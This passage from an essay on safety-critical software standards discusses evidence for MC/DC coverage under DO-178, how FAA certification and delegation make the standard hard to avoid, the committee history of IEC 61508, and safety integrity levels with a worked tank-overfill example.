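### Whether it finds errors

To measure how many errors MC/DC would catch, Chilenski first used a simple mathematical model. If a decision has N conditions, there are 2^(2^N) possible ways for it to respond to its inputs, and only one is correct. After M different tests, 2^(2^N − M) − 1 wrong versions would still pass. In the warning example, N is 3 and M is 4, so 15 wrong versions would pass. The model gives the probability of catching a wrong version as 1 − 15/256, or about 94%.

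As decisions get larger, the probability falls towards 50% with one test, which may be enough for statement coverage, and towards 75% with the two tests that decision coverage needs. With MC/DC, it never drops below about 94%. These figures assume that all wrong versions are equally likely, but programmers make some mistakes far more often than others. The model also considers only the number of tests, so any four different tests of the warning would score 94%, whether or not they satisfied MC/DC.

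His second method was closer to real programming. He generated logical expressions, inserted errors by fixed rules, and checked whether the smallest test sets satisfying MC/DC would reveal each error. The tests caught about 94% of errors in expressions with two conditions and 95% with four. With five conditions, where he could not analyse every expression, they caught 91% or 92%. Several of the inserted errors produced the same faulty logic, and when he counted these only once, the detection rate ranged from 89% to 94%. Unique-cause and masking MC/DC performed almost equally well.

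Chilenski had no faulty airborne software with documented errors to study, so his results depend on artificial errors. He also did not compare MC/DC with the same number of randomly chosen tests, and said it was unknown whether MC/DC would do significantly better on real errors. This gap is important because the case for MC/DC rests on choosing the tests carefully. He thought the main purpose of coverage was to show engineers where their requirements and tests are inadequate so that they can improve how they work, and that finding errors was a secondary benefit.

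Dupuy and Leveson tested the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. The software had about 6,000 lines of C, and a failure could have caused the loss of the satellite. They first tested it against its specification, using a simulator. Then they measured coverage and added tests until the tests satisfied MC/DC.

Much of the code that the first tests had missed was there to handle errors, such as a failed sensor. The extra tests uncovered several faults:

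- The program was supposed to use different figures for the satellite's inertia once its solar paddles had opened. An earlier version recorded the paddles as a single 0 or 1. The developers had changed this to four digits, one for each paddle, but had not updated the check everywhere. The program therefore used the wrong figures with the paddles open, and the effect was too small for anyone to notice in the simulations.
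- An incorrect reading from a magnetometer could crash the program.
- After an error in one sun sensor, the program ignored all of them. This was reasonable for a brief interruption but not if the sensor had failed permanently.

The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that it was worthwhile and that a weaker criterion would not have given the same level of safety.

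The first conclusion has better support than the second. Their study compares testing with and without coverage analysis, and a weaker criterion would probably have exposed most of the problems they describe, because the code had not run at all. They identify one problem that only MC/DC exposed, and say it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage would also have caught the error with the solar paddles. They attribute this to luck, because the condition happened to be joined to another by "or", and only MC/DC would have found the error if the two had been joined by "and". Their point about the logic is fair, but the error in the "and" case is hypothetical.

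Only 11% of the decisions in the HETE-2 software had more than one condition, so MC/DC had few chances to improve on decision coverage and was hardly more difficult to achieve. Dupuy and Leveson point out that the programmers had kept decisions simple by nesting one "if" inside another, which made MC/DC easier to achieve but the program harder to read and more prone to mistakes. A company that wrote code this way to reduce its testing could make its software worse. Dupuy and Leveson also stress that one satellite is too little evidence for general conclusions about MC/DC.

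Together, the two studies give good reasons to measure structural coverage and weaker reasons to insist on MC/DC. The committee chose a criterion that was logically stronger than decision coverage and still practical for large decisions. It had no experimental proof that the added strength would prevent accidents, and neither study later provided it.

### Whether companies have an alternative

Most objectives in DO-178B describe a result and let the company decide how to reach it. Elliott lists MC/DC among the exceptions, arguing that it is really a specific means of compliance, so no alternative means is feasible. If the aim is to show that a program's logic is thoroughly tested, a company with a better method should be able to use it, but the objective requires the tests to achieve MC/DC.

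Defenders of the requirement can answer that it leaves companies more freedom than this suggests. MC/DC is a measure of coverage, and companies can design their tests however they like as long as they base them on the software's requirements. They can measure coverage with a tool or by hand. Hayhurst and colleagues give a manual method, which is to draw the code as a circuit diagram and trace each test through it. Companies may also measure coverage on the compiled program instead of the source code if they can show that the two analyses are equivalent.

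DO-178C also recognizes alternatives to the usual tests. The contents list in the FAA's comparison shows that the standard still has a section on alternative methods, including exhaustive testing of inputs, which is practical for very simple software. Companies that use mathematical proof can use the supplement on formal methods.

Elliott is probably right about what happens in practice. A company that wants to replace MC/DC has to persuade the authority that its own method gives as much confidence, and nobody has measured how much confidence MC/DC gives in real airborne software. Doing the tests that the authority already expects is usually safer for the company. A broader objective, such as "test the logic thoroughly", would allow more methods but also bring back the disputes over DO-178A.

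## How aviation certification made DO-178 hard to avoid

The regulations on airliner systems do not mention DO-178C, so a company that dislikes MC/DC could in principle ignore the standard. In practice, a company that wants civil approval has little reason to try, because it needs the authority's permission before anyone can fly its product, and another method is harder to get accepted.

### From permission to fly to a number

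The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate. An airliner normally gets one by conforming to a design that already has a type certificate. Before the FAA issues a type certificate, the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* requires it to find that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the regulations. The law bans flying an uncertified aircraft, not selling one, but airlines do not buy airliners they cannot fly, so the effect on manufacturers is much the same.

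One of the regulations is section 25.1309, which has set safety criteria for the equipment and systems of large aeroplanes since 1970. Its current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September. Any catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause it. "Extremely improbable" means that the condition is not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of that type. An older European rule, reproduced in the FAA's *JAR 25.1309* (2022), used the same phrase.

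The numbers are in separate guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Worst effect of the failure | Required or allowed likelihood | Guideline, average per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Remote | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Probable | about 10⁻³ or less | D |

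The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore wanted the combined rate of catastrophic system failures to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every such failure proved impractical, so the British assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. An aircraft with more than a hundred could meet the limit for each condition and still exceed the total. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable.

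The FAA treats 10⁻⁹ as a guideline for engineering judgement. It can accept a calculated value up to three times higher, and it may find a lower one insufficient, especially if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA also restricts the numbers to "statistically controllable" hazards, such as the breakdown of a part whose failure rate engineers can estimate. Design mistakes in complex software do not fit that description, because nobody can measure such low failure rates in advance.

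The guidance deals with these mistakes separately. A company may be able to find design errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. But a complex system may have too many possible states to test, or states that can't all be listed. The company may then rely on "development assurance", which for software means a graded process like the one in DO-178. The guidance refers the company to the FAA's Advisory Circular 20-115, which recognises that standard.

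### Why a non-binding document became the default

The FAA issued the first version of this circular in 1982, when DO-178 was new, and revised it as RTCA revised the standard. The early versions did little more than draw attention to the current edition. *AC 20-115C* (2013) recognised DO-178C, and revision D followed in 2017. Under both, companies may propose another means of compliance, as they may under EASA's version.

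A company that wants to do something else can follow the FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011). This circular predates DO-178C, but the FAA still lists it as active. It asks the company to:

- reach agreement with the FAA before it starts to use the alternative
- describe the intent of every objective or activity it wants to replace, and show how the alternative meets that intent
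- show that the alternative gives the same level of assurance as DO-178B, using research findings, scientific evidence, industry best practice or other support
- provide evidence afterwards that it followed its plans.

The FAA will normally write an "issue paper", which records the proposal, any disagreements and how the two sides settled them. It may bring in its chief scientists and other specialists. If a company proposes its alternative late in a project, it should also explain how its work differed from its plan, and the approval may take longer. FAA guidance warns that other authorities may still refuse an alternative the FAA has accepted.

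The third step is the hardest. As with MC/DC, there is no measured level of assurance for the alternative to match, so the company has to persuade officials by argument. A company using DO-178 only has to show that it met the objectives, without having to show that they make software safe.

An alternative may not save much paperwork either. The company must provide at least a plan, a summary of what it did, a list of the exact software versions, data on the approved design and an account of how it will handle later changes. Most of this would be familiar to anyone who had used DO-178B. So although the FAA allows alternatives, they are unattractive to a manufacturer with an aircraft to deliver, because they add uncertainty at the start for savings that may never come.

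The FAA could have made DO-178 compulsory by writing it into the regulations, but regulations are slow to change. In 2006 the FAA asked an advisory group for consistent criteria for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. The group finished in May 2010, EASA adopted its recommendations in January 2020, and the FAA published its rule in August 2024. The FAA recognised DO-178C only nineteen months after RTCA approved it. Keeping the technical detail in a standard and a circular lets the authorities update it without amending the regulations.

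### How the authorities check compliance

The first document the authority usually sees is the plan for software aspects of certification. In it, the company describes the software, gives its level and explains how it will satisfy the objectives. If the company uses a supplement to DO-178C, the plan must also state which objectives apply to which parts of the software. Agreeing on the plan early reduces the risk of the late surprises that companies had under DO-178A.

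CAST, the group of certification authorities, developed reviews for DO-178B that take place at four points: planning, development, testing and the end of the project. At each one, the FAA or somebody acting for it examines a sample of the evidence. The company can then correct a poor test procedure before running thousands of tests. At the end, it submits a summary of what it did, including departures from the plan and known problems. The FAA may ask to see any other records.

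The FAA does not have to take part in all of this. If it stays out, the company can treat the objectives for dealing with the FAA as satisfied once it has produced the required documents. The amount of outside scrutiny the software gets therefore depends partly on how the FAA chooses to spend its time.

The company still has obligations after approval. Federal regulations in the eCFR require the holder of a type certificate to report certain failures, malfunctions and defects. If a company wants to reuse approved software in another aircraft, the FAA expects it to examine the software's service history and plan how to fix any safety problems. A company that changes the software must work out what the change affects and what to recheck.

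DO-178 also reaches equipment makers that never apply for a type certificate. The FAA publishes technical standard orders, which set minimum performance standards for articles such as radios and navigation equipment. A supplier can get an article authorised under one of these orders and then offer it to many aircraft manufacturers. The circular on DO-178C covers the software in these articles too. The manufacturer still needs approval to install the article, but the supplier can develop the software evidence once rather than for every customer.

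Manufacturers want to sell the same aircraft in America and Europe. A company with an FAA type certificate can ask EASA to validate it, which means accepting the American approval after any checks EASA considers necessary. Where the two sets of rules differ, the company must meet both or negotiate an exception. When the FAA proposed its new version of section 25.1309, almost every organisation that commented asked it to stay closer to the European text, and the FAA made changes to do so. The American and European circulars on DO-178C are also nearly identical, after two years of joint work. This strengthens the standard's position, because a company that follows DO-178C can use the same software evidence for both regulators, but might have to justify an alternative to each one separately.

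### Whether this was a success for voluntary standards

A company must provide some assurance of its software before it can put an airliner into service, but it may legally choose a method other than DO-178. People who describe DO-178 as a successful voluntary standard are right about that choice and about how the standard was written. Companies and regulators negotiated it in a committee, and no legislature decided that Level A software needs MC/DC.

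The law supplied three things that a committee could not have created for itself. First, it let the authorities block an aircraft before it enters service, when the manufacturer has spent heavily and needs approval to earn the money back. Second, it gave one main authority in each region the job of judging the evidence. An airline choosing between two aircraft would struggle to judge whether the software tests were adequate and might prefer the cheaper one, whereas the FAA has specialists who can ask for the records. Third, it put a similar burden on every competitor, so a manufacturer that tested its software properly did not have to fear losing orders to one that didn't.

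The FAA allows a company with an established DO-178B process to keep using that process for new software if it has no known deficiencies, has already produced approved software of at least the same level, and has not changed significantly. A company creating a new process should use DO-178C, so the new requirements fell first on newcomers. Established companies could agree to the revision knowing that they might not have to follow it straight away, which probably made consensus easier.

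The committees supplied the content of the requirements, and the early history suggests that this mattered a great deal. The FAA recognised the original DO-178 in 1982 and DO-178A a few years later, through the same circular it later used for DO-178B. The type certificate and section 25.1309 already existed. Yet DO-178 had no specific objectives, and people could not agree on what DO-178A required. The legal power to refuse certification did not by itself produce clear and demanding requirements, because somebody still had to work out what companies should do and what evidence would show that they had done it.

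DO-178B gave hazardous failures a separate level in 1992, but the FAA did not add that category to section 25.1309 until 2024. The idea was not the committee's alone, because FAA guidance had implied something similar since the 1980s.

The FAA also kept some control over the content. It has added its own guidance on software that operators can load or modify after delivery. It can decide how the danger of a failure determines the software level, and its decision overrides DO-178C's section on that subject. If the committee had set the levels too low, the FAA could have overruled it without waiting for a new edition.

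We know less about what would have happened without the law. Some companies would surely have used parts of DO-178B, since they already had good engineering practices and did not want their aircraft to crash. I know of no comparison with similar manufacturers who were free to ignore it. The FAA's permission to keep using DO-178B suggests that it did not expect every company to adopt the stricter edition at once, even after a committee of their peers had approved it. DO-178 is good evidence that a consensus committee can write demanding requirements for a regulator to use, but it gives little reason to think companies would follow them without a regulator.

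### Delegation to the manufacturers' own engineers

The weakest part of the system is that the person judging the evidence for the FAA may work for the company that produced it. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates*, the FAA may delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate to a qualified private person, and may also let that person issue the certificate. Congress has allowed this since at least 1958. The FAA can appoint individual engineers, known as designated engineering representatives, or authorise a unit inside a manufacturer.

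Delegation makes sense because engineers inside a company know its design well, and the FAA would need many more specialists to examine every test itself. The FAA supervises the people it appoints, can reconsider their decisions, and can withdraw their authority at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. DO-178 also helps because it produces records that an FAA engineer can inspect later.

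But delegation weakens the veto that gives DO-178 its force. At Level A, many objectives require someone other than the person who produced an item to check it, though both may have the same employer. If the FAA has also delegated the finding of compliance to the company, the programmer, the checker and the person who accepts the result for the government may all work there. Even if they do their jobs honestly, they may share the company's deadlines and assumptions.

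Some of the most important assumptions come before anyone applies DO-178. The software level depends on the worst effect of a failure, which often depends on how the pilots respond. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so the analysis may assume that the crew will respond correctly if the failure is easy to recognise and the correct response does not overload them. If that assumption is too optimistic, the company may classify a catastrophic failure as major and develop the software to Level C. It could then meet every Level C objective without doing the tests that Level A requires.

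Congress addressed this problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which followed the two 737 MAX crashes. For any airliner feature whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the Act requires the FAA to review and validate the underlying assumptions about human factors before it delegates a finding of compliance or the review of the feature's safety assessment. Tasks that the FAA decides are routine are exempt. As the Act also instructed, the FAA's 2024 guidance on section 25.1309 puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

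The copy of the U.S. Code that the Government Publishing Office certified in April 2026 still contained both the restriction and the general power to delegate. The Act required the FAA to examine the assumptions that can put software at the wrong level. After that, the FAA may still let a manufacturer's own engineers decide whether the software meets the objectives for its assigned level, including MC/DC.

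## The committees that wrote IEC 61508

A regulator started the work that led to IEC 61508, much as the FAA did with DO-178B. In the 1980s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law, wrote guidance on computer control. One of its engineers then chaired an international group that considered whether a worldwide standard was feasible. That group started in 1985, and the IEC published the last parts of the standard in 2000. The work took about fifteen years, compared with about three for DO-178B.

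### National guidance before the international standard

Refineries used computers for years before they relied on them for safety. They protected their plants with vents, relief valves and electrical relays, which could, for example, stop a tank from overfilling. Brazendale (1995) writes in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that HSE recognised the need for guidance on computer safety in 1981. HSE issued a small booklet, "Microprocessors in Industry", on how the traditional approach to safety would have to change once computers controlled plant and machinery. In 1987 it published guidelines on programmable electronic systems, meaning control and protection equipment that contains a computer.

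Brazendale, who worked for HSE, says the response to the 1987 guidelines showed a demand for a generic standard, and that this led to the international work. But the IEC had set up its task group two years earlier, so the guidelines probably gave the drafters material and support rather than the original idea.

Germany had two preliminary standards. Engineers used DIN V 19250 to decide how much protection a hazard needed. They answered questions such as how badly the hazard could injure someone and how often people were exposed to it, then followed the answers through a branching diagram called a risk graph to a requirement class. DIN V VDE 0801 covered the design of the computer system. While it was still a draft, the German testing organisation TÜV used it to certify small industrial computers for safety work. Brazendale notes that the hardware part of the IEC draft was similar in concept.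 Some manufacturers were therefore submitting products for this kind of outside assessment before IEC 61508 existed.

In the United States, the S84 committee of the Instrument Society of America (ISA) was writing a standard for process plants that was closely aligned with the IEC draft but put less emphasis on safety management. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, produced guidelines and a matrix that converts a verbal description of a hazardous event into a safety integrity level. exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, says the ISA committee and VDE 0801 provided much of the input for IEC 61508. *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world* (Easton, 2024) also lists 1989 work by EEMUA, a British association of companies that use engineering equipment.

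The European workshop EWICS TC7 was older than any of these. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, it had been writing guidelines on good practice for industrial computer systems since the late 1970s, and its guidance later went into IEC 880, a standard for software in nuclear plants. EWICS had no official role in standardisation, but many of its members also sat on national and international committees and could bring its ideas to them.

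IEC 61508 had so many forerunners that few of its ideas can have been new to the committees that wrote it. The forerunners don't show that most companies already followed these ideas, because a regulator's guidelines describe what the regulator wants, and the German certificates covered only the products that manufacturers chose to submit. The IEC committees seem to have generalized what regulators, test houses and some of the better companies were already asking for.

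### The IEC working groups

*Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) is an account by the HSE engineer most closely involved. The IEC set up a task group in September 1985 to assess whether a generic standard was viable. Bell chaired this group and then one of the two working groups that wrote the standard, according to his later company, Ron Bell Consulting. Working Group 9 dealt with software and Working Group 10 with systems as a whole.

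Bell ran HSE's electrical and control systems group from 1992 to 2006, so for much of the drafting a senior regulator chaired a committee whose work his own staff would use. In *David Lewis discusses the value of adopting a new international standard*, Lewis says HSE "played a major part" in developing IEC 61508 and would refer to it when judging whether companies had made their systems safe enough. Industry members who resisted a requirement could therefore expect an inspector to raise the same subject with them.

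Public explanations of the drafts give some idea of who else was involved. *Overview of Draft IEC International Standard* (Bell and Smith, 1991) came from HSE and Triplex, a Californian maker of safety controllers. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) came from HSE and the oil company BP. BP mostly buys safety equipment, which gives it a reason to want strict requirements for its suppliers. Wilson and Black complain that some vendors were claiming, without real evidence, that their products could detect nearly all of their own faults. Such disagreements within industry may have made it easier to agree on demanding rules, though the papers do not show how many buyers took part.

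The draft was numbered IEC 1508 until the IEC added 60000 to the numbers of its standards. The work began with worries about computers and software, but the drafters extended it to all electrical and electronic protection, including simple relays. They also designated it a basic safety publication, so other IEC standards must adopt its principles. The text could therefore affect companies in sectors that had sent nobody to the meetings.

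Brazendale points out that most standards of the time either described procedures, as ISO 9001 does for quality management, or set technical tests. The IEC draft did both because its drafters believed that neither alone was enough to prevent systematic failures.

IEC (1998) published the first part in December 1998. Parts 2 (hardware), 6 (worked guidance) and 7 (techniques) were a stage behind the rest in 1997 and came out in 2000. A second edition followed in 2010, and Bell chaired one of the two teams that revised the standard.

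### The 34 incidents and the safety lifecycle

HSE sorted 34 control-system incidents by the stage at which the primary cause arose, and traced 60% of the failures to mistakes made before the system entered service. This study was the main empirical argument for the draft. Brazendale reports that an inadequate specification appeared to be the most common root cause. Sometimes this was because nobody had analysed the plant's hazards thoroughly enough, and sometimes because nobody had considered how a control-system failure would affect the plant. Wilson and Black put modifications second among the causes of failure in protection systems. These failures usually happened because engineers changed something without considering its full effect on safety.

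Wilson and Black describe an incident in a chemical plant. If a fault occurred anywhere, the computer was supposed to leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm. It was also supposed to increase the flow of cooling water just after an operator added a catalyst to the reactor. One day a fault occurred immediately after the catalyst went in. The computer kept the cooling water at its old rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere through the relief valve.

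The program had done what its specification required. Tests based on the specification would have passed, and measuring structural coverage would not have helped. The company had carried out a hazard analysis, but either the analysis was not thorough enough or the analysts misjudged how the programmer would interpret their requirements. Wilson and Black think that checking the specification against each way the control system could fail would probably have revealed the problem.

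The standard addresses this with a safety lifecycle, which runs from the first concept of a system until the system is no longer available for use. The ILO Encyclopaedia's simplified version has five phases: specification, design and implementation, installation and commissioning, operation and maintenance, and later changes. In the full version, each phase has an objective, a set of activities and an output that the next phase uses. A company that wants to modify a system must assess how the change would affect safety and return to the appropriate phase.

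The study fits the lifecycle well, but it probably did more to justify the lifecycle than to inspire it. Bell and Smith were already presenting a lifecycle model in 1991, and in 1995 Brazendale still described HSE's publication of the 34 incidents as forthcoming. However, HSE may have noticed the pattern long before it published the figures, and exida credits HSE's accident studies with promoting the idea of a lifecycle.

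It was also thin evidence for a worldwide standard. Brazendale says the sample was too small for the results to be statistically significant, though he cites other studies in which specification errors accounted for most software faults. HSE looked only at systems that had failed, so its figures cannot show how often a poor specification leads to an accident. The committee therefore had better evidence for the lifecycle than SC-167 had for MC/DC, but no proof that following the lifecycle would reduce accidents.

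### What the drafters disagreed about

By 1997 much of the text was close to final, but some arguments were still going on. Wilson and Black say most of the difficulties were not technical. Countries had different laws about risk and different relationships between companies and regulators, practices varied between industries, and some people feared that existing plants would have to meet the new standard. They describe several of the disputes:

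| Subject | The objection | What the drafters did |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Some countries said it was outside the group's scope | Reworded the requirements and called them "management of functional safety" |
| Hazard and risk analysis | Some people wanted fixed limits on risk, and others wanted to leave the subject out | Required an analysis but left the method open |
| Other protection, such as relief valves | Instrument engineers seemed to be telling other engineers how to do their jobs | Asked only that engineers take the other protection into account |
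| Documents | The draft appeared to demand a large number of new ones | Removed every document title but still required companies to record the information |
| Simple systems | Many requirements were irrelevant to them | Let companies leave out requirements if they justified it when planning |

In most of these cases the requirement survived but became less specific. A company still had to manage safety, analyse its hazards and keep records, but had more freedom in how to do so. Where members could not agree on one method, the drafters often put the alternatives in a non-binding annex. Wilson and Black warn against assuming that all these options are equally good, or that each will satisfy the law in every country. A manager who chose the least demanding option could claim to follow the standard and still fall short of what a regulator expected.

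The technical disputes ended in a similar way. Members wanted to state how well particular arrangements of hardware would perform, but they couldn't agree because there were too many arrangements and too little reliable data. They settled for agreeing on the methods engineers should use to work out the performance. Wilson and Black expected this to reward good evidence, since a company unsure of its equipment would have to spend more on hardware or testing.

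The standard was still demanding despite these compromises. In *Collected stopgap measures*, a 2018 mailing-list discussion, one contributor said the 2010 edition had almost 60 documentation requirements for software.

### Why it took so long

In the 1990s an international standard could take up to ten years to produce. Emmet and Bloomfield examined the reasons in their 1997 paper, *Viewpoints on Improving the Standards Making Process*. Using a method devised for finding weak points in engineering processes, they divided the drafting into steps and looked for what could go wrong at each one. They also observed and interviewed members of EWICS TC7.

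In such a body, an individual writes a section, a small group reviews it, the full committee reviews the combined document, and outsiders then comment. Reviewers may send the draft back at any stage. Members may also have second thoughts about a proposal once they are back at work, or have to consult their employers. The draft can repeat these stages indefinitely.

Some delays arose because members had not done their "homework" or came to a meeting without the latest draft, but Emmet and Bloomfield concluded that problems with consensus were "the real barrier". A group would think it had agreed on something, and then somebody would challenge the agreement, deliberately or by accident. Often the only record of an agreement was in members' memories, so a change of membership could reopen the question. They recommended that committees agree on principles before writing detailed clauses, record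 how they reached agreement, and encourage people with minority views to speak early. The DO-178C committee later had a similar problem with the reasons behind DO-178B's objectives.

Emmet and Bloomfield considered EWICS typical of many such bodies, and thought its process might even have been better than most because political interests had less influence there. They did not study the IEC groups or measure how many months each kind of problem took, but Wilson and Black's account of the IEC disputes, published in the same year, supports them. The drafters spent much of their effort finding words that people with different laws and habits could accept.

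### Whether industry controls the process

The computer scientist Martyn Thomas thinks industry's influence is a more fundamental problem than delay. In the 2018 discussion, he called IEC 61508 "a decent standard for the 1980s" that is no longer fit for purpose, and said nobody could repair it because the process was "dominated by industry". He argued that few others can afford to take part fully, and that companies are good at standardising plugs and sockets but bad at putting the public good ahead of their commercial interests. He wanted independent experts to write such standards and industry to decide whether to follow them.

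Peter Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld who sits on German and international committees for the standard, estimates in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity* (2019) that attending the international and German meetings costs about €23,000 a year. Travel to the international meetings accounts for about £6,000, and most of the rest is the value of 20 to 22 working days. Over the four or five years that a revision nominally takes, the total is roughly €100,000. A large company can easily afford that, but it is a lot for an academic or a small charity.

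Ladkin also reports that while the IEC was preparing the second edition, Thomas sent comments on the software part to the British national committee, which rejected them as "out of scope". Ladkin says they were in scope, and that nobody discussed the decision on the public mailing list to which several committee members belonged. The national committee decides which comments to pass on, so a comment it rejects never reaches the international team.

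Ladkin's own record is mixed. In 2009 an engineer asked him whether a short annex on "proven in use" software was a reliable guide. The annex deals with judging software statistically from its past operation. He consulted Bev Littlewood, a leading researcher on software reliability, who said the annex was not reliable. The two began working on a replacement, and nine years later they were still trying. Ladkin says some companies send negotiators with little expertise, and that he has encountered verbal bullying and filibustering in standards work.

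He had more success with formal methods. In 2010 most members of the German software group opposed introducing them into the development of critical software. Although he was an outsider with no company behind him, he persuaded the group to change its mind. By October 2016 it had agreed on a proposal, which went to the IEC in March 2018, and an international project team then took it up.

Thomas and Ladkin both had proposals that committees resisted, so they are not neutral witnesses, and Ladkin's account of the British decision omits the committee's side. Defenders can also point out that the process is formally open. In the 2019 exchange, Andrew Banks replied that anyone can join the panel of their national standards body, and that national bodies may comment and vote on the later drafts. Countries are using this right in the current revision. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019)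 reports that the IEC received more than 250 comments after it asked for changes in 2017, that over 30 national committees took part, and that more than 20 task groups were working through the comments.

Ladkin replied to Banks that the right to comment does not ensure that a valid criticism reaches the authors or that they act on it. He is probably right, as Thomas's case illustrates. The right belongs to the national committee, and an individual has to persuade that committee first. Ladkin suggested that three independent experts review each standard before publication and that their reviews be public. At about €2,000 each, the reviews would cost very little compared with what the members spend. He admitted that companies might try to influence the reviewers too.

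He did not accept Thomas's alternative, however, because somebody would have to decide who counted as an independent expert, and that decision is also political. He also did not think majority voting would be better, because large companies could fill a committee with their own people and outvote the critics. Under consensus, a determined minority can at least delay a decision, although a company can use the same power to block a requirement.

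Thomas and Ladkin agree that the consensus process suits plugs better than software methods. Committee members may argue over the shape of a plug, but they need a single design and can see whether it works. Software engineers disagree about whether formal methods are useful and which programming languages are acceptable, and no test of the finished product settles these disagreements. This may explain why Ladkin thinks IEC 61508 has worked relatively well for digital hardware, such as industrial sensors and railway axle counters, and much less well for software. Bill Black, a British member of the committee, told him that the world was much better off with the standard, despite its faults, because there had previously been no basis for judging such hardware. Black overlooked the German certification work, but his account supports the view that the committees raised the requirements for many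 hardware suppliers.

### The third edition

In October 2026 the second edition is still in force, sixteen years after its publication. Once the IEC formally declares a revision open, the committee has two years to finish, so the teams working on the third edition decided to put off that step until they had a draft that dealt with all the national comments.

Committee members were still deadlocked over cybersecurity in early 2019. Ladkin wanted to make it compulsory to consider attacks when analysing hazards, and to write and meet requirements against them. Other members wanted to remove cybersecurity from hazard analysis and leave it to separate standards. Ladkin later linked their position to large companies that keep their safety and security departments apart.

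The IEC released a committee draft in October 2022. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, warned that parts of it would make some people very unhappy. National committees commented until January 2023 and then received a draft for voting. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the software part, went out in February 2025, and voting on it closed that May. DIN (2025), the German standards body, opened the general part to public comment in November, months after the international vote on that draft. Comments from the German public might still influence the final text, but they came too late to affect Germany's vote on the draft.

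Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, an entry on a website that tracks standards, gives 13 November 2026 as the closing date for the last vote on the general part, which is consistent with the 61508 Association's forecast of publication in early 2027. That part will have more detailed requirements on people's competence and new ones on the independence of those who carry out assurance. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* says the software part adds requirements on regression testing, repeating earlier tests after a change to check that everything still works. The IEC teams have therefore been more willing to add requirements than the committee that revised DO-178B "without raising the bar".

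The annex that Ladkin and Littlewood wanted to replace has changed too. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* describes the revision as new wording, explanations and examples, which sounds more modest than the replacement they had in mind.

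## Safety integrity levels and what they require

Most of the technical requirements in IEC 61508 depend on a safety integrity level, or SIL. Each SIL applies to a safety function, a specific task that a protection system must perform. IEC's overview of the standard gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. A company identifies these functions through a hazard analysis. It then uses a risk assessment to decide how reliable each one must be, and expresses that reliability as a SIL.

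### From a tolerable risk to a level

For each hazardous event, the company estimates how bad the consequences would be and how often the event would happen without protection. It also states how often it could tolerate the event, and the protection has to reduce the frequency to that level. Brazendale explains that the standard does not set the tolerable frequency because how safe a plant should be is a legal question.

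The final draft of the general part, from IEC (1997), has one scale for systems that rarely have to act and another for systems that act often or all the time:

| SIL | Acts rarely: average probability of failure on demand | Acts often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
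| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

An emergency shutdown that a plant needs less than once a year belongs on the first scale, and a controller that constantly limits a machine's speed belongs on the second. The two scales are roughly equivalent for a system that has to act about once a year, because a year has nearly 10,000 hours. Nobody may claim a figure better than the bottom of the SIL 4 band for a single system, which the drafters thought was the limit of what complex systems could achieve at the time.

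A company without good figures can use a qualitative method instead, such as the American matrix or the risk graph behind the German requirement classes. In the version of the matrix that Brazendale reproduces, engineers rate the severity of the event (minor, serious or extensive), its likelihood, and the amount of other protection. A minor event never requires more than SIL 2. When an extensive event has the highest likelihood and the least other protection, even a SIL 3 system is not enough by itself.

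### A worked example

Suppose a storage tank would overfill dangerously once every 10 years if nothing stopped it, and the company can tolerate one such event every 2,000 years. It plans to install a trip, made up of a level sensor, a controller and a valve that shuts off the flow into the tank. The tolerable yearly frequency divided by the unprotected one is 0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005. The trip must therefore fail on fewer than one in 200 demands, which is in the SIL 2 band.

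The engineers now have to check whether the equipment is good enough. Suppose it develops dangerous, undetected faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. A stuck valve, for example, looks like a working one until somebody tries to close it. To find such faults, the engineers run proof tests at regular intervals and repair whatever has failed. A fault can appear at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If the failure rate is λ and the interval is T, the average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2.

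| Proof test | Calculation | Average probability of failure on demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 | 0.0044 | Meets the target of 0.005 |
| Every two years | 10⁻⁶ × 17,520 / 2 | 0.0088 | In the SIL 2 band but misses the target |

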